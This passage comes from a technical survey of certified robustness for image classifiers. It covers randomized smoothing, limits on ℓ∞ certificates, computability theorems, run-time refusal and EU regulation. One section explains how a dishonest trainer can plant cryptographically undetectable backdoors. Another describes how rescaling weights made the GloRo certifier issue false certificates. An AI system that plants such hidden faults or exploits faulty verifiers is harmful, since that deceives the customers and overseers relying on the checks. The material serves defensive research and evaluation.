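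Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same label. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is at least 0.001 for every p above 0.99993. Sampling can therefore establish only that p_A is at least 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.8. Even if f returned "ship" for every possible image, the certified radius would be at most 3.8σ. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to 4.35σ, a 14% increase for ten times the work.

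"Certified" therefore has a statistical meaning here. For each image, the random noise that the program draws creates at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a radius within which g is not constant. A valid certificate rules out every successful perturbation within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of perturbations that succeed. Among 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates may be false on average, and nobody can tell which. An attacker who can submit the same image thousands of times might eventually get a false certificate for it.

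Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower rate would require many more copies. But the increase is modest. With α at one in ten million, all 10,000 certificates hold at once with 99.9% confidence. This lowers the ceiling from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and using 2.3 times as many copies restores it.

### Base classifiers that can cope with noise

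The theorem holds for every f, but it gives a useful radius only if f recognises very noisy pictures. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, many times longer than the perturbations in question. An ordinarily trained network has never seen such pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that its certified accuracy falls sharply compared with that of a network trained on noisy images. (The paper also proposes a faster way to compute certificates.)

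Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier with the same noise they used for the vote. Later work instead places a denoiser in front of the classifier. Diffusion models are well suited to this because they generate images by removing noise step by step. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Hu and colleagues report that diffusion denoising has improved the results further.

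The noise level σ determines how large a radius can be certified. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Certifying 12% of the images at radius 3 required σ = 1, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

### Barriers for other norms

An ℓ2 radius of R implies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows each value to change by only two thirds of a grey level. Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies, σ must then be at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white.

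Gaussian noise might simply be the wrong choice for the ℓ∞ norm. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider every possible noise distribution. They require a guarantee that holds for all base classifiers: whenever the winner's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than a gap γ, the label must not change within an ℓp radius ε. For p > 2, the noise in at least 99% of the pixel values must then have a variance of at least order

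ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − γ)/γ².

For the ℓ∞ norm, this variance grows in proportion to d.

If some base classifier could reliably distinguish the noise from a shifted copy, its votes at the original and shifted images would differ enough to break the guarantee. The noise must therefore make every permitted shift hard to detect. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the image by a distance of order ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, and masking all these shifts requires a lot of noise.

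The bound's growth rate is more informative than its constant. For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, the explicit bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.09 per value. Gaussian noise needs a level of 2.6 to provide the same guarantee, and the theorem does not rule out another type of noise that provides it at a level between the two.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, object that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence against smoothing, and they prove a limit on the certificate itself. If a method uses only the probabilities of the labels under random perturbation, then for p > 2 it cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. This limit holds for any noise distribution, even one that changes from image to image. A narrower result in *Curse of Dimensionality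 on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best dependence on d when all pixel values receive independent noise from one distribution.

The barrier does not apply to the ℓ1 norm. Yang, Duan and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 39% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, which is large enough to cover an attacker switching four values from black to white.

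A fourth result limits even ℓ2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and co-authors for noise that is symmetric around zero. The certified ℓ2 radius is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p_A of the noise. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, which cancels the factor 1/√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. It shrinks only if the noise must keep the same total length as the number of pixels grows. The paper proposes "dual" smoothing to weaken this limit.

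Cohen and colleagues also point out that a higher-resolution image remains recognisable at a higher noise level σ. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, averaging each block halves the noise, so σ can double without loss of accuracy. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d then both double, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The ℓ∞ barriers are therefore most serious when the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs.

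Designers can also drop the restriction that every pixel gets equal noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses different noise levels for different pixels, because some pixels matter more to the classification. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. If half of the pixels have σ = 0.25 and the others σ = 1, the region extends four times as far along the noisier pixels. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it still depends on the 0.25, so for the usual threat model the method helps only if the new noise makes the vote clearer. Yang, Duan and colleagues' ℓ∞ barrier applies to such noise too, and to diffusion denoising, which can improve the vote but still bases the certificate on label probabilities alone.

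Methods that use more than these probabilities can avoid the barrier. For example, interval-trained networks have certificates at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 because their verifier uses the network's weights.

### The two families compared

| | LipNeXt (2026) | Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Network for ImageNet | two billion weights, built for a Lipschitz constant of 1 | standard ResNet-50, trained on noisy images |
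| Certified at a small ℓ2 radius | 41.2% at 0.14 (accuracy 57.0%) | 49% at 0.5 (accuracy 67%) |
| Certified at ℓ2 radius 1 | 22.4% (accuracy 41.0%) | 37% (accuracy 57%) |
| Certified at larger ℓ2 radii | not reported | 19% at 2, 12% at 3 |
| Cost of a prediction | one run of the network | 100 runs, 0.15 seconds |
| Cost of a certificate | no further run | 100,100 runs, 110 seconds |
| Kind of guarantee | certain, if L is right and rounding is covered | false with a probability of at most 0.1% per image |

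Smoothing has the higher certified scores, although its figures are seven years older and predate diffusion denoising. An image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at 0.14, so smoothing leads at the smaller radius too. Its scores come from only 500 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 99% confident that its score on future images is at most 6.8 percentage points below the measured score. Smoothing's lead is more than twice that margin at radius 1, but only slightly larger than it at radius 0.14.

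The higher scores require much more computation. At 110 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 images one after another would take nearly 13 days, whereas a Lipschitz network returns a radius with every prediction. A camera system that has to react to each frame could use LipNeXt's certificates, but it could use smoothing's only if it ran the noisy copies on many processors at once.

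## What no algorithm can compute or detect

Computing time is the main limit on the verifiers and training methods described so far. Several theorems show that even with unlimited time, no algorithm can always compute a suitable network or detect when its own answer is wrong. These theorems treat pixel values as real numbers, of which a computer can read only finitely many digits. For ordinary digital files, a separate result from cryptography shows limits on what fast tests can detect.

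### Deciding from approximations

In the standard model of computation with real numbers, an algorithm can access a number x only by requesting approximations, each with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ for any specified k. It can make as many requests as it needs, but it must produce an answer after finitely many, and the answer must be correct whichever valid approximations it received.

No algorithm in this model can always decide whether x is above zero. Suppose x is 0 and every approximation the algorithm receives is 0. A correct algorithm must eventually answer "no". If its most precise request allowed an error of 2⁻²⁰, the same approximations would also have been valid for x = 2⁻²⁰, and the algorithm would have wrongly answered "no" there too. An algorithm that makes random choices can't be right with probability above 1/2 for every x either, because if it answers "no" with probability above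 1/2 when x is 0, it also does so for some positive x.

The difficulty disappears if x is never exactly zero, because the algorithm can read better and better approximations until one is farther from zero than its possible error. If x is always either at most 0 or at least 0.01, a single approximation with an error of at most 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) is enough.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

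Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem about computing networks in the same paper as their instability theorem for fixed architectures. It also fixes an architecture, and it requires a training set of at least 3G inputs, where G is the instability theorem's limit on the number of linear pieces. This is 303 inputs for one hidden layer of 100 units and 30,603 for two such layers. The loss can be any function for which a value of at most ε guarantees that every output is within η of its label, for some η below 1/2. Mean squared error meets this condition if ε is small enough.

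The algorithm only has to return the outputs, on the training inputs, of some network whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and not the network's weights. Such a network always exists. But for every randomised algorithm and every probability p below 1/2, there are training sets on which the algorithm fails with probability above p. It fails if its list of outputs differs from that of every such network by at least 1/4 − 3η/4, which is 0.175 for η = 0.1.

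The proof uses the same striped data as the instability theorem, in which the second feature is δ for label 1 and 0 for label 0. As an example, we can take one point from each of the first 303 stripes, a network with 100 hidden units, and η = 0.1.

- If δ is positive, the shortcut network max(0, x₂/δ) has zero loss. Every network within ε of the minimum therefore has outputs within 0.1 of all 303 labels.
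- If δ is zero, all the points lie on a line, where the network has at most 101 linear pieces. As in the instability theorem, that is too few for 303 alternating labels, so every network is off by at least 1/2 at some point.

The correct lists of outputs in the two cases therefore differ by at least 0.4 at some point. The two training sets differ only in δ, and an algorithm that stops after finitely many requests cannot distinguish δ = 0 from some small positive δ. It returns the same list for both, so that list is off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases.

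Bastounis and colleagues stress that this failure does not come from gradient descent getting stuck in local minima. A machine given a perfect minimiser for every rounded training set would still fail, because rounding may have turned a small positive δ into zero.

The theorem is weaker than its summary suggests. An algorithm that returns the labels is correct for every positive δ and fails only at δ = 0, where even the best networks of this architecture get some labels wrong. Given a guarantee that δ is positive, an algorithm can measure it precisely enough to build a shortcut network. So the theorem does not describe a case in which some network fits the labels but no algorithm can find such a network. It also does not concern stability, since the shortcut network has a robust accuracy of zero.

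Bastounis and colleagues draw the broader lesson that proving something exists may not provide a way to compute it. The universal approximation theorem says that neural networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, but it gives little information about how to compute those networks. In some areas of mathematics, existence proofs do lead to algorithms. Suppose every polynomial equation in some family could be proved, from the standard axioms, either to have a whole-number solution or to have none. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that settled a given equation and, if a solution existed, try whole numbers until it found one. Training on real-valued data is different because the program never has a complete description of its training set.

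### How many digits an algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, prove a finer-grained result about image reconstruction. An MRI scanner, for example, may record fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the measurements. A common way to choose among them is to minimise a formula that favours images with a sparse description (one with few non-zero numbers). For any such collection of problems, there exists a network that maps the measurements to an image that minimises the formula.

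Computing that network can be possible at one accuracy and impossible at the next. For any whole number K above 2 and any number L, there is a class of problems with all of these properties:

- No training algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network accurate to K digits with probability above 1/2.
- An algorithm can produce a network accurate to K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
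- An algorithm can produce a network accurate to K − 2 digits from at most L training samples.

The problems are well conditioned by the standard measures, so the usual warning signs of numerical trouble are absent.

A small example explains how a limit on digits can arise. Find the x₁ and x₂ with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| for which a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 0.006, where a₁ and a₂ are both extremely close to 1. If a₁ is larger, the solution is about (0.006, 0), and if a₂ is larger, it is about (0, 0.006). An algorithm that sees only approximations cannot always tell which is larger. Any single answer is about 0.0042 or more away from one of the two solutions, so an error below 0.001, or three correct digits, is out of reach. But (0.003, 0.003) is always within 0.01, which is two correct digits. Replacing 0.006 by 0.000006 moves the limit three digits further. (The example does not explain why K − 1 digits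 can require unlimited data.)

In an experiment by Colbrook and colleagues, two kinds of trained network behaved as the theorem predicts. Their errors stayed at about 0.0030 and 0.0026 on a class of problems for which three digits of accuracy are impossible.

Colbrook and colleagues also give a condition under which an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks. Roughly, any two sparse images that differ clearly must produce clearly different measurements. The small example violates this condition because its two solutions give almost the same measurement. For problems that satisfy the condition, Colbrook and colleagues construct networks called FIRENETs, whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how close the image is to being sparse. The condition is similar to the gap between ships and frogs in classification, since both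 exclude nearly identical inputs that need different answers.

### Classes that a program can recognise

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) study classifiers on real-valued inputs. They call a class semi-decidable if some program stops and confirms membership for every input in the class, although it may run forever on inputs outside it. The positive real numbers form a semi-decidable class, but zero and the negative numbers together do not, because no finite number of approximations to zero can rule out a very small positive number.

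A classifier is computable exactly when all its classes are semi-decidable, meaning that each class has a test that stops on exactly the inputs in that class. If they are, a program can run all the tests in parallel and output the label of whichever one stops.

If every list of 3,072 real numbers between 0 and 1 is a permitted input, no classifier that uses two or more labels is computable. As an image of a ship gradually changes into one of a frog, the label must change at some point, and there the same problem arises as with x = 0. A program can approximate the network's scores because they change continuously, so the difficulty lies in turning the scores into a label.

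Restricting the inputs can remove the problem. If the only permitted inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, labelled "ship", and numbers between 2 and 3, labelled "frog", a program only has to compare a good enough approximation of the input with 1.5. Adding a third label, "neither", for all other numbers brings the problem back, because the boundaries between labels are then permitted inputs.

Boche and colleagues also state that a classifier cannot be computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other, which is too strong by their own criterion. For example, suppose one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is the numbers between 1 and 2, with 1 itself excluded. A program that requests better approximations of the input until they place it on one side of 1 will always stop, although nobody can say in advance how many digits it will need.

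For a ReLU network with rational weights, these results do not affect inputs where the network is known to be stable. If the stability radius is 0.01, the network gives every approximation with an error below 0.01 the same label as the exact input. The problematic inputs lie on the boundary between labels, where no classifier can be stable.

### Warnings about wrong answers

Boche and colleagues prove that when no algorithm can approximate a function accurately on every input, it is often also impossible to warn users exactly when an answer is wrong. Suppose the inputs form a connected region and no algorithm can approximate the function to within ε everywhere on it. Then, for any computable approximation of the function, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the approximation is within ε of the true value.

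One example is the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers, 0 at zero and 1 for positive numbers. The smooth function (2/π)·arctan(x) is within 0.1 of it for every x whose absolute value is greater than about 6.31. A program can confirm this for any such x, but no program can decide for every x whether the two functions are within 0.1 of each other, because it cannot settle the case where the absolute value of x is exactly at that threshold.

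Boche and colleagues conclude that, for such problems, digital computers cannot always detect their own failures. A cautious warning system is still possible. It could request an approximation of x with an error of at most 0.01 and warn unless the approximation exceeds 6.4 in absolute value. This system never misses a failure, but it sometimes warns needlessly. For x very close to 6.4, the outcome depends on which approximation it received. An incomplete verifier that returns "unknown" is cautious in the same way, so the theorem does not rule it out.

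### Learning a network from its outputs

Boche and colleagues also show that no program can recover every neural network from n examples of its inputs and outputs, even if the program knows the architecture. The result applies to architectures with at least three units in the first hidden layer and to inputs from a bounded region. For any such program and any distance fixed in advance, there is a network for which the program returns weights farther than that distance from those of every network that computes the same function on the region, however well the n examples are chosen.

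A network with a tiny spike suggests why. Three ReLU units can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 10⁻⁶ and width 10⁻¹². The spike's slope is two million, so some of the weights must be large. But if the program reads outputs with an error of 10⁻⁶, it may read only zeros and return the same weights as for a network that is zero everywhere. Reading more digits would reveal this spike, but would still miss a sufficiently lower one.

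A spike of that height rarely matters in practice, and learning becomes possible once small errors are acceptable. For any tolerance ε, Boche and colleagues prove that a program can always find a network whose outputs on the training data are within ε of the correct ones. In their proof, the program goes through the networks of the architecture with rational weights and stops at the first one that fits. This search always ends because the data came from some network of this architecture, and rational weights can approximate that network's weights as closely as needed.

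This positive result is compatible with the negative result of Bastounis and colleagues. The search succeeds when δ is positive, because the shortcut network could have produced the labels, but the guarantee does not apply when δ is zero, because no network of the architecture could have produced them. The search also does not select for stability, so it may well stop at an unstable network.

If the size of the unknown network's weights has a known limit, the program can also compute a radius around each training input within which its own network differs from the unknown one by at most ε. This guarantees good answers on new inputs near the training data, but covering all possible images this way would take far too many training images. Suppose each network's output changes by at most ten times the largest pixel change, and the two networks differ by at most 0.05 on the training data. They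 then differ by at most 0.1 on any image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0025 of a training image. A grid of training images that leaves no image farther away than that needs 200 levels for each of 3,072 values, or more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ images.

### Digital data

Most of these obstacles disappear for quantised data, where all inputs and weights are multiples of a fixed step. In this setting, Boche and colleagues prove that a program can find a network that exactly reproduces the outputs on any training set generated by a quantised network of the given architecture. They also prove that for each such network, some training set lets the program recover the whole function. This second result is less useful than it sounds, because inputs can be arbitrarily large and a single example can therefore be chosen to encode all the weights.

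If the quantised inputs also come from a bounded range, every classifier is computable, because a program could contain a table with the label of every input. For CIFAR-10 images, such a table would have 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, entries.

Boche and colleagues caution that quantising real inputs can change their labels. Suppose the true label depends on whether a scene's brightness is above 0.5, and a camera rounds the brightness before the classifier sees it. Rounding can change the label of scenes close to 0.5, and no program can decide for every scene whether it has done so. This doesn't matter if the task is to label stored files, but if the task is to label the scene in front of the camera, the file may not determine the answer.

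Stability is decidable for stored images. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 levels, so the image has at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, perturbed versions, and a program could run the network on all of them. For a ReLU network with rational weights, complete verifiers can also decide stability under real-valued perturbations. Even the best robust network is computable in principle. An architecture with 32-bit weights has finitely many versions, so a program could calculate the worst-case loss of each on CIFAR-10 and keep the best. These exhaustive searches would take far too long to finish. For digital data the obstacle is running time, so the results on NP-hardness and cryptography are more relevant than those on computability.

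Bastounis and colleagues defend the real-number model by pointing out that ordinary software rounds its numbers. A base-2 computer cannot store even 1/3 exactly. Numerical analysts can often show that a rounded calculation gives the exact answer for a slightly different input, so a realistic theory should allow for inexact inputs. Bastounis and colleagues cite the mathematician Stephen Smale, who argued that algorithms which require exact arithmetic "can offer only limited understanding". The model also identifies problems that cannot be fixed by using more digits. For example, 64-bit rounding can hide a very small difference between two measurements near 1, and 128-bit rounding can still hide a smaller one.

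However, a training set is a finite file, and a developer needs a good network only for that file, not for every list of real numbers it might approximate. The failures also occur at or very near particular values, such as δ = 0 or a brightness of 0.5. If brightness varies randomly and continuously, it equals 0.5 with probability zero, so a program that keeps requesting digits will almost certainly stop. The theorems are therefore best read as warnings about tasks where the answer jumps, and they do not rule out certificates for inputs away from the jump.

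### Faults planted by the trainer

Cryptographic limits on detection also apply to digital files. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

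If the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor works like a digital signature. The altered input carries a hidden code that only the key's owner can produce, and the classifier changes its answer when the code is valid. A tester would have to forge the code to trigger the backdoor. A customer who can inspect the network might notice the part that checks the code, but for certain training methods the company can hide the backdoor even from someone who reads all the weights. It does this by drawing the random numbers used in training from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains the key. Telling this distribution from an ordinary one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

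Certificates remain safe under the theorem, because a valid one also covers perturbations that the trainer planned. But the theorem implies that certificates must be hard to obtain for the training methods with fully hidden backdoors. If a fast verifier could certify many images for an honest classifier, at a radius large enough to include the backdoor's perturbations, then counting its certificates would be an efficient test for the backdoor, because it could not certify any image that the backdoor affects in a backdoored classifier. The theorem rules out such a test, although a verifier with unlimited time could still find the fault. Detecting trigger patches is hard in the worst case by Wurm's result, whereas here a dishonest trainer can produce hard cases on purpose.

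A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proposes a method that relies on assumptions about the task instead of trust in the trainer. Suppose the customer knows that the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, and the supplied model is right on 99% of random inputs. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the customer draws a random r and subtracts the model's answer at r from its answer at x + r. For a linear function, f(x + r) − f(r) equals f(x). If r varies much more widely than x, both queries look like ordinary random inputs, so any code hidden in x is lost and the result is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the error further. The method extends to some other functions with a known mathematical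 structure, but nobody has shown that the correct labelling of photographs has one.

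## Judging a claimed guarantee before use

People who want to use a classifier often know only a single figure for its stability, such as "81.7% certified robust accuracy". Six questions help to decide what it is worth:

1. Which inputs does the claim cover: one photograph, a test set, or future inputs from the same source?
2. Which perturbations does it cover? The answer needs a norm, a radius and the scale of the pixel values. A radius of 0.5 is half the full range on a scale from 0 to 1, but half a grey level on a scale from 0 to 255.
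3. Does the claim rest on a proof or on an attack that failed?
4. Does the proof hold for the rounded arithmetic of the program that will run, and is the program that computes the certificates correct?
5. What share of the data is both correctly labelled and certified, and what happens to the rest?
6. Who trained the network, and could that person gain from a false claim?

A failed attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and even that limit means little if the test has the known signs of weakness. Some "certificates" are statistical. *PRoA* (2022) samples random perturbations of an input and certifies that at most a chosen share of all such perturbations change the label. If 10,000 random perturbations leave the label unchanged, that share is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The linear ship-and-frog classifier would pass this test on an image whose label an attacker can change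 by shifting each value by two grey levels.

The fourth and sixth questions are connected, because a dishonest trainer can publish a network online that exploits a faulty certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, explain how the GloRo software issued its false certificates for MNIST images. They trained an ordinary network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This hardly affects the true Lipschitz constant. But to avoid dividing by zero, the software adds 10⁻⁹ to a divisor, which makes the computed constant far too small when the weights are tiny. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%, not the 98.42% that the software computed.

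The software also certified, at any radius, every image whose scores were all equal, although such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary. Testing a certifier on one network is not enough to rule out such faults. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) points out that even proving a certifier correct for one architecture does not guarantee that it is correct for others.

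### The questions applied to LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that their LipNeXt network with 512 million weights has an accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and a certified robust accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

The claim covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It is not evidence about larger or more varied photographs, such as those in ImageNet.

The perturbations are very small. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by a single grey level already exceeds the radius.

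The claim rests on a proof, with no attack or random sampling involved.

The arithmetic is the weakest point of the guarantee. The network has 32 blocks, and each multiplies its input by three matrices that should be exactly orthogonal. If errors let each matrix stretch its input by 0.1%, the whole network could stretch it by 10%, and a certificate for 36/255 would be valid only up to about 33/255. Hu and colleagues give no bound on this error. A user could find one by computing an upper bound on each finished matrix's spectral norm and allowing for rounding when the network runs.

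As for the share of the data, the network labels 7.3% of the test images wrongly and another 11.0% correctly but without a certificate.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University trained the network. Users do not have to trust the team's certificates, because they can recompute them from the weights. But even correct certificates do not rule out a backdoor triggered by a visible sticker.

### From a test set to future inputs

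Suppose a network labels 60% of n test images correctly and with a certificate. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share exceeds the true share for the source by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / (2n)),

which is 0.0122 for 10,000 images. With 95% confidence, the robust accuracy on the source is therefore at least 58.8%. (The method gives a false lower limit for at most one test set in 20.) For LipNeXt, the same calculation gives 80.5%, if its certificates are correct.

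The first of the calculation's three conditions is that the test images are independent draws. If 10,000 images consist of 100 frames from each of 100 videos, neighbouring frames are nearly identical and only the videos are independent. So n is 100, t rises to 0.122, and the lower limit falls from 58.8% to 47.8%.

The second condition is that future inputs come from the same source as the test images.

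The third is that nobody used the test images to train or choose the network. Researchers often break this rule in small ways. Hu and colleagues compared several designs for LipNeXt, and the chosen design's scores match their main results, so they apparently made the comparison on the test images. The effect was probably small, since the certified scores for the four activation functions they tried differ by at most 0.7 points at 36/255.

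If a developer picks the best of k networks that were all fixed before anyone saw a test score, replacing ln 20 with ln(20k) corrects the limit. For 100 networks, t is 1.9 percentage points, and for a million it is only 2.9. This correction can fail when developers use test scores to decide what to try next, as researchers across the field have done with CIFAR-10 for years. Testing the finished network on new images avoids the problem.

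Verification could in principle improve such statistical limits. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) proves that the improvement depends on how likely a new input is to fall inside a region a verifier has already checked. For photographs this probability is usually tiny, because a new picture of a ship is rarely within 8/255 of an old one. The paper leaves the practical use of its result to future work.

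### Very rare failures

A classifier certified on a set of data can still fail on unseen inputs, and testing can only put an upper bound on how often. If a share p of inputs fail, n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p tests without a failure. For example, 10,000 tests without a failure support a rate below 0.03%. A rate below one in a billion requires about three billion tests, or about 4.7 billion if the plan allows for one failure.

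Certificates do not reduce these numbers. A certificate covers infinitely many perturbed versions of an image, but the image is still only one draw from the source. Running a network on three billion images is feasible, but people also have to label them correctly. At five seconds per image, labeling them would take one person about 475 years without a break.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A classifier that labels ten camera pictures a second labels 36,000 in an hour. If any wrong label could cause a catastrophe, the permitted error rate per picture would be about 3 in 10¹⁴, which is far too low for testing to establish. Designers must therefore ensure that a single wrong label cannot cause a catastrophe, for example by adding an independent backup system.

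### Certificates at run time

A system can also compute a certificate for every new input and refuse to answer when the certified radius is below a threshold ε, passing those inputs to a person or a slower verifier. If an attacker alters a photograph by at most ε and the system certifies the altered version at radius ε, the original lies within the certified radius. It would therefore have received the same label, although that label may still be wrong.

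Tobler and his co-authors wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets developers prove that a program meets its specification. The certifier computes bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant once, which took 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The proof does not cover rounding in the network itself.

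The following table shows the losses that refusal would cause on their test sets. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and certified scores that Tobler and colleagues report.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without refusals | Refused | Accuracy on answered inputs | Refused although the label was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 4.3% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 16.4% | 95.1% | 9.6% |
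| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 53.9% | 77.9% | 21.8% |

The answers become more reliable, but on CIFAR-10 the system refuses more than half of the images and still mislabels more than a fifth of those it answers. The proven certifier explains little of this, because the original software certified at most 0.3 percentage points more on the same networks. The CIFAR-10 network has a plain fully connected design, which may be too limited for the task. LipNeXt would refuse between 11.0% and 18.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images at nearly the same radius, depending on how many of its wrong labels are certified.

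An attacker can also try to cause refusals. For a Lipschitz network, a perturbation of length ε can reduce the certified radius by at most ε, so an image is guaranteed an answer under attack only if its original radius is at least 2ε. With a threshold of 36/255, LipNeXt answers at least 81.7% of the test images correctly when nobody attacks, but a correct answer is guaranteed under attack for only 68.6%, the share certified at 72/255. The attacker may be able to force refusals on the other 13.1%. This matters less for a photo archive, which can leave a picture unlabelled for a day, than for a car, which needs a safe response within a fraction of a second.

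### When the source changes

A hospital that replaces its scanner can no longer rely on a statistical limit calculated from the old scanner's images. If a share s of future images comes from the new scanner and nothing is known about the network's performance on them, the lower limit of 58.8% falls to (1 − s) × 58.8%. This is 52.9% for s = 10% and zero once all images come from the new scanner.

A certificate for a single image remains valid because it depends only on the image and the network. The hospital can also monitor the share of refused scans without labelling them. A sudden rise suggests the source has changed, but a constant share is weak reassurance because the network can misclassify a scan with a large margin.

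A Lipschitz bound can rescue part of the statistical guarantee if the change is small. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, prove that

average loss on the new source ≤ average loss on the old source + ρ · K · L.

Here L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and K limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The shift ρ is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to be distributed like the new ones. The theorem assumes that the correct labels depend on the input in the same way as before. It also requires an upper limit on ρ, which users must choose in advance or estimate from data.

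The theorem can bound the error rate only indirectly, because the error jumps at the decision boundary. It applies instead to a loss that is 1 for wrong labels and falls steadily to 0 as the right label's margin grows to 0.5. The average of this loss is never below the error rate. For a network with L = 1, K is about 2.8, so a shift of 0.05 adds at most 14 percentage points to the average loss. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a shift of that length changes each value by less than a quarter of a grey level. Brightening every picture by two grey levels is a shift of about 0.43, for which the theorem guarantees nothing.

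### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data and other attacks. The article does not set a perturbation radius or minimum robust accuracy, or require a proof.

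These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

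The postponement was partly a response to late technical standards. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, says that the law "defines the outcomes" while standards are meant to set out how organisations can comply. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods, which include the verifiers that prove stability. The series does not specify what share of inputs must be proved stable. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

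In 2024, the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, verify the trained model's stability and robustness, and estimate how well its performance carries over to new data. Formal methods are one way to provide this evidence, but the paper does not require them.
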